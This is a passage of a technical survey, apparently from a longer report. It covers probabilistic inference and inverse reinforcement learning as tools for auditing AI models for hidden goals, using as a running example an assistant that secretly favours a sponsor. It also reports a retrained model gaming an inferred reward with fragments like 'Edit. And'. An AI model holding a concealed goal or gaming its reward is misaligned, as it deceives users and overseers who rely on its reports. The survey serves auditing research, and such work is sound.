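Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) suits problems that unfold in steps, such as a long conversation. Take the earlier assistant with five interacting hidden features, whose 100-turn conversation was too long for exact inference. SMC might instead track 1,000 guesses, or *particles*, each with a value for all five features. Each turn has three steps:

1. **Extend.** Draw each particle's new features at random, given its features at the previous turn.
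2. **Reweight.** Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observed output given these features.
3. **Resample.** Draw 1,000 particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal again. Good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.

The whole conversation takes only 100,000 particle updates. Many versions, including the one in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), resample only when the *effective sample size* gets too low. To calculate it, each particle's share of the total weight is squared, and 1 is divided by the sum of those squares. With 1,000 particles, it equals 1,000 if all the weights are equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight.

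SMC also gives an unbiased estimate of the evidence, and its accuracy improves with the number of particles. However, resampling can eliminate a hypothesis before the outputs that support it arrive. Suppose an assistant has a fixed hidden goal with a prior of 1%, so that 10 of the 1,000 particles include it at the start. If the first 99 turns contain no information about the goal and the algorithm resamples at every turn, random resampling has about an 80% chance of removing all ten. In that case, no remaining particle would include the goal, even if the last answer made it obvious.

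### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The observer chooses a family of simple distributions, such as those in which all traits are independent, and searches it for the distribution closest to the posterior.

The search needs a score that does not depend on the unknown evidence. By Bayes' rule, P(x) = P(x, z) / P(z | x) for every z. Dividing the top and bottom by q(z) and taking logarithms gives:

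log P(x) = log [P(x, z) / q(z)] − log [P(z | x) / q(z)]

This holds for every z, so it also holds on average, whichever distribution we use for the average. If we average over q, the last term, including its minus sign, becomes the KL divergence from q to the posterior:

log P(x) = (average over q of log [P(x, z) / q(z)]) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average on the right is at most the log evidence. This is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Since the log evidence is a fixed number, raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. If we average over the posterior instead, the sign changes and we get an upper bound:

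log P(x) = (average over the posterior of log [P(x, z) / q(z)]) − KL(posterior ‖ q)

Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with an initial guess of 50% for the sponsor goal:

| | No sponsor goal | Sponsor goal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability P(x, z) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Guess q(z) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| log [P(x, z) / q(z)] | −3.219 | −2.120 |
| True posterior | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The evidence is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, with a logarithm of −2.526, and the posterior probability of the goal is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. Averaging the two logarithms with the guess's weights gives the lower bound, −2.670, and averaging them with the posterior's weights gives the upper bound, −2.395. Exponentiating these bounds puts the evidence between 0.069 and 0.091. The logarithmic bounds differ by 0.275, the sum of the two KL divergences, so a small gap would show that the guess is close to the posterior.

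We could compute the upper bound only because we already knew the answer. In a large problem there are too many terms to average exactly, so the observer has to estimate each bound from samples. The lower bound needs samples from q, which is chosen to be easy to sample from, but the upper bound needs samples from the true posterior, which is what the observer is trying to find. If the samples are only approximate, the estimate may not be an upper bound. For example, samples from a chain stuck at the hypothesis without the goal would give −3.219, far below the true value.

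*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique from earlier work by Roger Grosse and others, which draws a hypothesis from the prior and then draws outputs from that hypothesis. The hypothesis is then an exact posterior sample for those outputs, so inference methods can be tested against it. This works for simulated data, but not for the transcript an auditor actually has.

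A single exact posterior sample is enough, and additional samples from q tighten both bounds. With two samples, the lower bound is the average logarithm of the mean of two weights, with both samples drawn from q. For the upper bound, one of the two samples comes from the posterior instead. In the example, the bounds become −2.598 and −2.460, which halves the gap between them.

Treating traits as independent can make the answers overconfident. Suppose an odd answer has two possible explanations, the sponsor goal and an innocent liking for the brand. The posterior is 49% for each one alone, 1% for both and 1% for neither, so the sponsor goal has a probability of 50%. The best approximation that assumes independence gives the sponsor goal a probability of about 98% or about 2%, depending on where the search starts.

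This happens because KL(q ‖ posterior) is an average over q. It heavily penalises any probability that q gives to nearly impossible hypotheses, but only mildly penalises ignoring half of the posterior. A balanced q with independent traits must put 25% on "both" and 25% on "neither", which gives a divergence of 1.27. Concentrating q on one explanation reduces the divergence to 0.67. The opposite divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), would favour the balanced answer, but minimising it again requires posterior samples or a substitute for them.

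### Loopy belief propagation

Loopy belief propagation runs an algorithm designed for polytrees, which are networks without loops, on networks that have loops. Judea Pearl published the original algorithm in the 1980s. Each variable sends each neighbour a message, a short list of numbers that summarises the observations on the sender's side of the link. On a polytree, multiplying a variable's incoming messages and rescaling the result gives its exact posterior.

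In a network with loops, the same procedure may never finish, so the loopy version repeats it until the numbers stop changing. Information can travel around a loop and be counted more than once. In the extreme case, an observation that favours the sponsor goal by 3 to 1 arrives along two paths and is counted as 9 to 1, so a probability that should be 75% becomes 90%.

Ajroud, Omri and colleagues (2012), in *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks*, review tests of the algorithm on four networks by Kevin Murphy, Yair Weiss and Michael Jordan. Its estimates converged on three of them, often close to the exact answer. On the fourth, a medical network called QMR-DT, they oscillated between two states. Damping the updates usually stopped the oscillation, but several of the resulting answers were quite inaccurate. Ajroud and colleagues conclude that convergence guarantees a good approximation,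 which is hard to reconcile with the inaccurate answers on QMR-DT.

QMR-DT, a network that connects many rare diseases to the symptoms they cause, resembles a model an auditor might build to connect an assistant's rare hidden traits to its answers. The similarity is worrying because loopy belief propagation gave oscillating estimates on QMR-DT, which Murphy and his co-authors partly attributed to the diseases' low prior probabilities. The method has been more successful at decoding error-correcting codes.

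### Amortised inference

The methods so far start again for every new set of outputs. *Amortised inference* trains a neural network once to turn observations directly into approximate posteriors. One recipe is to draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate outputs from it, and train the network to predict the hypothesis from the outputs. After enough simulated assistants, the network can estimate the probability of a sponsor goal from a new transcript almost instantly. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret a model's activations, rely on a similar shortcut.)

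A network can learn a sum of very many terms without training ever requiring the full sum. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains that the training target can be a single randomly chosen term. The mean of the possible terms minimizes the average squared error, so a well-trained network outputs that mean in one pass.

In principle, training a large enough network on enough data yields the exact posterior. But this doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular transcript, and the network may assign high probability to the wrong properties when an assistant is unlike any in its training simulations. One remedy is to use the network's output as the proposal for importance sampling, which makes the evidence estimate unbiased again but requires more computation per transcript.

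Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied the idea to chains of thought. They used a technique called a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to train a copy of a language model to generate reasoning that could link a given question and answer. The goal was for the copy to produce each chain with a probability proportional to the joint probability that the original model assigns to the chain and the answer, given the question.

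Hu and colleagues first tested GFlowNet training on random numbers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original model gave answers that were far from uniform, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001, while ordinary reward-maximising training taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution badly skewed. On arithmetic with four numbers, GFlowNet training reached 75% accuracy, against 20% for training on worked examples and 14% for reward maximisation. With five numbers, more than in any training problem, it reached 41%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues did not resolve how to find good reasoning when the possibilities are more complex.

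### Running inference on language models

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to find rare bad outputs. The hidden variable is a whole text, and the observation is that the text is toxic. The posterior is the distribution of the model's toxic texts. The evidence is the probability that the model writes a toxic text, which is useful for estimating how often rare harmful behaviour occurs.

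A language model writes from left to right, but whether a story is toxic may depend on its last sentence. Ordinary SMC might therefore discard an opening that was about to turn toxic. Twisted SMC weights each unfinished text by a *twist function*, an estimate of how likely the text is to end up toxic if the model continues it. Computing this likelihood exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, so Zhao and colleagues trained a network to approximate it. Poor twists waste particles but do not bias the evidence estimate, because the final step uses the real toxicity classifier.

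One test used a small model of children's stories and looked for stories to which the classifier assigned more than a 99% probability of being toxic. Plain sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Importance sampling with the original model as the proposal generally found none. SMC with learned twists eventually produced tight bounds on the evidence, and using the twists to choose each next token gave equally tight bounds with far fewer samples. This last proposal was so good that resampling made no difference.

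Twisted SMC can also bound its own error. The gap between its upper and lower bounds on the log evidence limits how far its samples are from the true posterior, measured by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Computing the upper bound requires one exact posterior sample, which Zhao and colleagues got by generating stories until one met the condition. If a behaviour is too rare to find this way, only the lower bound is available, and it cannot show on its own that the samples miss a mode.

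The same tools showed that other training methods can miss parts of the posterior. On a text-infilling task, PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, had a KL(posterior ‖ q) of 14.1, while a method that minimises this divergence directly reached 4.9. PPO instead minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), the divergence that makes variational inference overconfident.

**How many particles are enough?** Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved that the error of SMC on a text of H tokens is at most H × √(C(1 + D)/N). The error is the largest difference in the probability of any event, N is the number of particles, C is the most that one token can multiply the chance of the desired outcome, and D measures the error of the twists. For 1,000 tokens, perfect twists and C = 2, the bound guarantees an error below 10% only with more than 200 million particles. Real runs may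 need far fewer because this is a worst-case bound, but even with perfect twists, the number needed can grow at least as fast as the square root of the length.

The experiments also showed that a good task score is weak evidence of accurate inference. On controlled tasks, better twists gave more accurate samples, as the theory predicts. On maths problems, SMC usually beat picking the best of 32 independent attempts, but twists with a larger measured error often led to more correct answers. An auditor estimating the probability of a hidden goal needs to cover the whole posterior, which isn't necessary for finding one good solution.

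**Sharpened distributions.** Much of the work since 2025 tries to improve reasoning by sampling from a *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power such as 4 and rescales. This favours texts that were already likely under the model. Rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, so the computational problem is the same as for a posterior. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used a Metropolis–Hastings method that cuts the current text at a random position, rewrites everything after the cut, and accepts or rejects the result. They named exponential mixing time as the main drawback of such methods.

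*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) explains why these chains get stuck. If a model chooses induction at token 20 of a 1,000-token proof, a random cut falls early enough to change that choice only about 2% of the time. The other cuts only rewrite details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. They proved that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the mixing time then depends on the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea to run up to 12.6 times faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaced the chain with particles, and matched or beat the chain in 13 of 16 comparisons while running 7 to 40 times faster.

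The gains do not appear on every benchmark. On 90 problems from the American maths competition AIME, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the Metropolis–Hastings sampler solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than always choosing the most likely next token. The sampler also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Some of the faster samplers are less exact than they appear. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) shows that one of them amounts to twisted SMC with three shortcuts: it estimates the twists by sampling, considers only the most likely next tokens, and works in blocks.

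*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier work in a direction closer to auditing. It trains a second model to propose bad outputs while the first model learns to avoid them. The first model produces fewer bad outputs as it improves, so it cannot supply its own bad examples for long. Training the proposer q to minimise KL(posterior ‖ q) encourages it to cover many kinds of bad output instead of repeating one. In a toy test with two-token outputs, where the probability of bad outputs could be computed exactly, ordinary training soon stopped reducing that probability much. The new method kept reducing it without lowering average reward, though each training step took about twice the computation.

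*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) runs MCMC and SMC on hypotheses written in plain language, with a language model proposing the revisions. An auditor could in principle use this format for a hypothesis like "favours the sponsor unless it suspects a test". MCMC still accepts fewer changes as the hypotheses improve, and can get stuck. SMC still has to rewrite duplicates after resampling, or the population may collapse into copies of a few hypotheses.

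### The methods compared

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | About e^L draws for a KL divergence of L | Unbiased evidence estimate | Misses hypotheses that the proposal rarely produces |
| MCMC | The mixing time, which can be exponential | Converges to the posterior, with no deadline | Stays in one mode and looks converged |
| SMC | Particles × steps | Unbiased evidence estimate | Drops hypotheses before the outputs that support them arrive |
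| Variational inference | One optimisation, often fast | Lower bound on the evidence | Overconfidence |
| Loopy belief propagation | Rounds of local updates | Exact on polytrees | Oscillates or settles on a wrong answer |
| Amortised inference | Expensive training, then very fast | Exact only if training is perfect | Errors on unfamiliar cases, without warning |
| Twisted SMC | Training the twists, then SMC | Unbiased evidence estimate, and a two-sided bound given one exact sample | Poor twists discard promising texts |

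## Can a system's goals be worked out from its choices?

An observer can narrow down a system's goals from its choices only by assuming something about how the system turns goals into choices. The sponsor example supplied that assumption by giving the exact rate at which an assistant with the goal would mention the sponsor. An auditor who has only the system's behaviour must work out the goal and its effect on behaviour together.

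The main method for inferring goals from choices is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, a numerical description of what the agent is to pursue, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and seeks a reward function that would explain it. Both describe the agent's situation as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. The agent's *policy* is the probability of each action in each state.

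Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and found that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This method quickly gives a single answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is the agent's actual reward function.

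### Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

One family of equivalent reward functions has a simple formula. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any potential Φ works, as long as it is zero in states where the episode ends. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s) on leaving it. Over a whole episode these amounts cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

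Suppose γ is 0.9, the shopping assistant's only reward is for satisfied users, and the state "the user is looking at the sponsor's page" is given a potential of 5, with every other state at 0. Opening the page then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, which the delay discounts to 4.5. These cancel, so the assistant has no more reason to open the page than before, but an observer who happened to infer the reward function with the potentials included would report a large reward for opening it.

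*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what stays ambiguous about a system's goals when the observer has unlimited data of a given kind and knows how the environment works. An "episode" here is a complete run from a starting state, and a "fragment" is any part of one.

| Data | What stays ambiguous |
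|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choice probabilities of a noisy agent | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of the same action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable events |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole episodes | The same, and the overall scale |
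| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Always the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and signs of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for impossible events |

Moving reward between outcomes can leave a system's choices unchanged. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each produces the same choices as a reward of 10 for one and −8 for the other.

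Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. An error-free judge always prefers an episode worth 10 to one worth 9 or to one worth 1, so its choices don't show the size of the gap. A noisy judge makes more mistakes when comparing 10 with 9 than 10 with 1, so the frequency of mistakes does show it. But this works only if the noise follows the assumed formula exactly and the observer knows the noise level.

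The ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who wants a second agent to act well in the same environment can use any reward function that makes the right actions optimal. But predictions about behavior in new environments are much less reliable.

### Strong preferences or steady choices

The usual formula for noisy choice gives the probability of picking A over B as 1 / (1 + e^(−d/λ)), where d is how much more the agent values A and λ is the noise level. An agent that values A 1 unit more than B, with a noise level of 1, picks A 73% of the time, as does an agent that values A 10 units more, with a noise level of 10. Observing more choices does not distinguish the two agents, because multiplying every reward and the noise level by ten leaves the policy unchanged in every environment.

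For a single agent with constant noise, this is only a choice of units. It becomes a problem when the noise may vary. Suppose the assistant recommends the product that is better for the user in 95% of simple cases but only 73% of complicated ones, so d/λ falls from about 3 to 1. Either the assistant gives the user's interests a third as much weight in complicated cases, or it gives them the same weight and makes more mistakes. The difference matters to an auditor, who can't tell which explanation is right from the percentages alone.

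Random mistakes are also the easiest kind of irrationality to handle. Most algorithms use one of three models of behaviour: perfect optimality, the noisy formula above (*Boltzmann rationality*), or a similar model that also rewards variety in the agent's actions. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that all three assume the agent is optimal, with more or less noise, which is wrong in most situations. People, for instance, repeat the same mistakes, and an algorithm that assumes errors are random will infer a preference from a repeated mistake.

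### Why simplicity does not separate goals from irrationality

Dropping the fixed model and inferring the agent's irrationality from the data too does not work, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy. Even a policy that covers every possible situation is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would turn that reward function into that policy.

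Take an assistant that steers users towards the sponsor whenever it can. All of these explanations predict its behaviour perfectly:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Selling the sponsor's products is good | Competent |
| Selling the sponsor's products is bad | Reliably picks the worst action by its own standards |
| Nothing matters | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed script |
| One point for whatever the assistant in fact does | Takes the most rewarding action at each step |

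Scientists normally deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argued as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more lines than a program for the pair.
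2. A few more lines turn any program for the policy into the explanation with the fixed script, or into the one that gives a point for whatever the assistant does.
3. These empty explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation there is.

Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner minimize it also takes only a few lines of code, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes an agent that wants something from one that wants the opposite.

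Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is considerably longer than the empty ones. It has to include, for example, the fact that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and do so more for chocolate than for wine. They argue that this conjecture is plausible but do not prove it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the right answer is short in some language, but choosing that language requires already knowing the answer. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the script explanation runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone does not help either, because each of the empty explanations makes one of the two trivial.

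How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the goal for. Armstrong and Mindermann were considering a machine that learns human preferences in order to serve them, and a reversed sign would be disastrous there. They cite a result that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour. The ambiguity matters less to an auditor who only wants to predict what an assistant will do, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ only if something changes the planner but not the reward, as a capability upgrade might.

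### Assumptions and experiments that help

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable degree of rationality. They note that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since the argument applies to people too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

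In one example, Alice is playing poker and has a very strong hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Reading the procedure in her head would show which goal she has, if we knew what its parts stood for. Watching her in other situations, such as when she already knows Bob's cards, would usually show it too, but only because we assume that she is reasonably competent at getting what she wants.

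An auditor can make a similar assumption about an AI system, but it is harder to justify. An assistant that fails to help may be incompetent or may be pursuing something else, and assuming competence rules out the first explanation without evidence.

Once the observer accepts noisy rationality with a known noise level, experiments can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first describe how much there is. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function f produces that policy:

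f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

Each choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes next, so the policy is consistent with any value of v(s), the agent's long-run value of being in state s. With 100 states and five actions, the reward function has 500 entries, but the policy supplies only 400 independent probabilities, so 100 numbers stay unknown.

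Changing how much the future counts (γ) can show whether a system values an action for itself or for what follows. Suppose recommending the sponsor brings an immediate reward a, compared with recommending a rival, and a further reward b one step later. The assistant's preference for the sponsor is then a + γb. With the noise level set to 1, if γ is 0.9 and the assistant picks the sponsor 73% of the time, then a + 0.9b = 1. The assistant may like recommending the sponsor for its own sake (a = 1, b = 0), or it may dislike doing so but want what follows. Now the auditor arranges for half of all conversations to end after the recommendation, which lowers γ to 0.5, and the rate falls to 55%. That gives a + 0.5b = 0.2, so b = 2 and a = −0.8, which means the assistant dislikes recommending the sponsor but does it for the later reward.

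Cao and colleagues proved that two policies serving the same reward function determine it up to an added constant, as long as the discount factors or the effects of actions differ enough between them. A single agent's policy in a single environment can also be enough if the agent faces a deadline, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches. When the observer can choose the environments freely, a few may be enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for which the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

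In practice, a small change in γ makes the estimate of b unreliable. If the auditor could lower γ only from 0.9 to 0.85, recovering b would mean dividing a small difference by 0.05. An error of 0.1 in one measured preference would then shift b by 2, as much as its true value, and measuring a preference near 73% to within 0.1 takes about 2,000 answers. The assistant also has to believe that the conversation may end, and its goal must stay the same across experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that no number of environments helps if the assumption about rationality is wrong, because their four kinds of explanation predict the same choices in every environment.

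### What it costs to keep every candidate

The data rarely single out one reward function, so it makes sense to report a posterior over possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The latent variable is the reward function, and the likelihood of a candidate is the probability that an agent pursuing it would make the observed choices.

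Working out that likelihood takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem for each candidate reward function to find out what an agent with that function would do. One standard method, *value iteration*, repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. With 1,000 states that can all lead to one another, ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, each round of updates takes about 10 million multiplications, and it takes about 90 rounds to shrink the error by a factor of 10,000. A Markov chain Monte Carlo run that tries 10,000 candidates therefore needs about 9 trillion multiplications, or two and a half hours at a billion a second. If 20 yes-or-no features describe the state, there are about a million states, and the same run takes about 300 years.

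*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents ValueWalk, an algorithm that reduces the computation needed by proposing the long-run values of actions and deriving the reward function from them, rather than the reverse. It calculates the reward for each action by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the action's value. This takes a single round of updates per candidate, but does not reduce the number of states.

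### The Alignment Auditor

There is no planning problem if each choice ends the episode. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model this way, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action that ends the episode.

The method was tested on a case with a known answer. Language models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters were trained to avoid toxic text, with an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. The audit compares continuations of about 20 tokens that the original and trained models give to the same prompt. The aim is to recover the objective, on the assumption that it favours the trained model's continuation.

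The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of the text. Each weight has a normal prior centred on zero. The probability that one response is preferred to another follows the noisy-choice formula with a fixed noise level, so the method assumes the trade-off between preference and noise rather than inferring it. Bou and colleagues cannot compute the posterior exactly, so they approximate it using variational inference with an independent normal distribution for each weight. This gives a best guess for each weight and a margin of uncertainty around it.

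They then split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each as the prior for the next. They track uncertainty with the *log-determinant*, which here is the sum of the logarithms of all the variances. Lower values mean a tighter posterior.

| | Toxicity, 1B model | Toxicity, 8B model | Helpfulness, 1B model | Helpfulness, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's response ranked higher | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
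| Single texts ranked correctly (AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error on single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

AUROC is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A larger model helped a good deal with toxicity and very little with helpfulness, where calibration got worse. (The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.053 for its pairwise probabilities on the 1B toxicity model. A quarter of those comparisons came out wrong, and each wrong one should add at least 0.25, which makes 0.062 the minimum. The paper recalibrates probabilities before scoring them, which may explain the difference.)

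Bou and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the uncertainty is useful. In the first, they inserted irrelevant keywords as markers and checked which signal could detect the affected texts. The toxicity classifier was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58. The inferred reward reached 0.63 to 0.71, and its variance reached 0.86 to 0.88. In the second, the variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, but this is largely expected, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with distance almost by definition.

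The most practical test was to train the original model again, using the inferred reward. Toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true classifier when the reward came from round 2 or later. When it came from round 1, the model learned to game the reward by replacing toxic text with fragments like "Edit. And".

So the method can recover a usable objective, but the evidence that it reduces non-identifiability is weaker. The main support is a comparison on the 1B model, where one round gave a log-determinant of −196 and five rounds gave −897, at nearly the same accuracy. But exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both runs used the same pairs, the extra tightening came from the approximation or from longer optimisation. The tightening was also modest if the audit used all 2,048 dimensions of the model's internal states, since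 the average margin of uncertainty then shrank by only about 16%.

Independent distributions also cannot represent this kind of ambiguity. Suppose "praises the sponsor" and "praises expensive products" always occur together in the data, so that only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Suppose also that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and that the data amount to 99 measurements of the sum, each with an error of 1. The true uncertainty about either weight is then 0.71, and more data of this kind will never bring it below 0.7. The variational approximation gives 0.1. Its uncertainty would keep shrinking as data accumulated, even though the observer learned nothing about which of the two the model was trained to do.

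Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive and that they tested only small and medium-sized models. They also had a version of each model from before the training they were studying, and a single objective they had chosen themselves. Audits of models with planted goals are a harder test.

### Which goals show in behaviour

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule asked which kinds of hidden property show up in behaviour. They had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play 36 characters in a grid world full of encounters with guards, merchants and prisoners. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems", which are moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from good to evil and from lawful to chaotic, rather than beliefs about facts. They then trained classifiers to identify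 the character from the record of 10,338 episodes, about 1.2 million steps in total, that remained after filtering.

The classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time. The best one identified the belief system 34.0% of the time, compared with 24% for an older type of network and 11% for guessing. The predictions captured 1.95 of the 2.00 bits needed to specify the motivation, but only about 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to specify the belief system.

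Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how many outlooks can lead to the same act. A character who wants wealth keeps going after valuables, but one who helps a stranger may be acting out of compassion or duty, obeying a rule, or keeping a balance. Exploitation has fewer possible explanations, and the classifier did best on chaotic evil characters (59.4%) and worst on lawful neutral ones (23.2%). Raising the share of encounters that test values from 30% to 81% of the grid improved the older network's score only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

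The 34% could mean that the behaviour lacked the answer or that the classifier missed it, and Starace and Soule leave this open. Poor acting may be part of the cause. In one example, a chaotic evil character is offered power over helpless prisoners and reports the abuse to the authorities, yet the scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for fidelity to the character. The result for motivations was near-perfect partly because the record included questions that the characters asked, such as what a sceptre was worth, and because Starace and Soule had kept only episodes that matched the assigned profile well.

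The classifiers' accuracy also did not carry over to other models. When different language models played the same characters, the classifiers identified the motivation only 59 to 64% of the time and the belief system 11 to 22% of the time. On Llama 3.3-70B, the largest model, the classifier labeled 99% of the episodes lawful good. A blind judge found the acting just as coherent, so the classifiers had apparently learned how one model expresses a goal. An auditor who trained a detector on one model and used it on another would get confident answers, with no warning that they might be wrong.

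### Is there a goal to find?

All of this work assumes that the system has a goal. In these experiments someone gave it one, but a deployed system may not have a goal that definite. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no objective measurement can establish what a system is directed towards, or how strongly.

Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and co-authors, which scores a system by how well the hypothesis that it is maximising some quantity predicts its actions. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the mouse could be after this cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to hunger, and that a goal can always be specified more finely than the observations require. A second mouse adds another problem. If it moves away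 from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which. The computation needed to model agents that reason about one another grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They are no more hopeful about inferring goals from a system's internals. Systems can implement the same goal in very different ways, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system, as when an agent seeks cheese but represents only "something yellow". They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks do not encode goals, because running each network on examples of both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned.

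Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what goals they have. They also accept that goal measures can be practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them.

After that concession, the dispute is smaller than their title suggests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also define a belief by how well attributing it predicts behaviour, and they still want to know whether a model is deceiving anyone. An auditor can test how well a description of a system's goals fits the system. The question of whether the assistant wants the sponsor's commission or just likes the sponsor's name has an answer if the two would ever lead to different recommendations, say for a product on which the sponsor pays nothing. An auditor who thinks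 of that case can try it. If no such case exists, the assistant's recommendations do not depend on the answer.

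## How far does past behaviour limit what a system may do in new situations?

Past behaviour alone limits very little of what a system may do in a really new situation. Most of the useful limits come from assumptions about the system. An auditor cannot test every case in advance, since some would be dangerous to stage and nobody has thought of others. One cautious approach is to keep every hypothesis that fits the behaviour so far, work out what each one predicts for the new case, and plan for the worst prediction. This relies on *partial identification*, which means finding the range of answers that fit the data when the data do not determine a single one.

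### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

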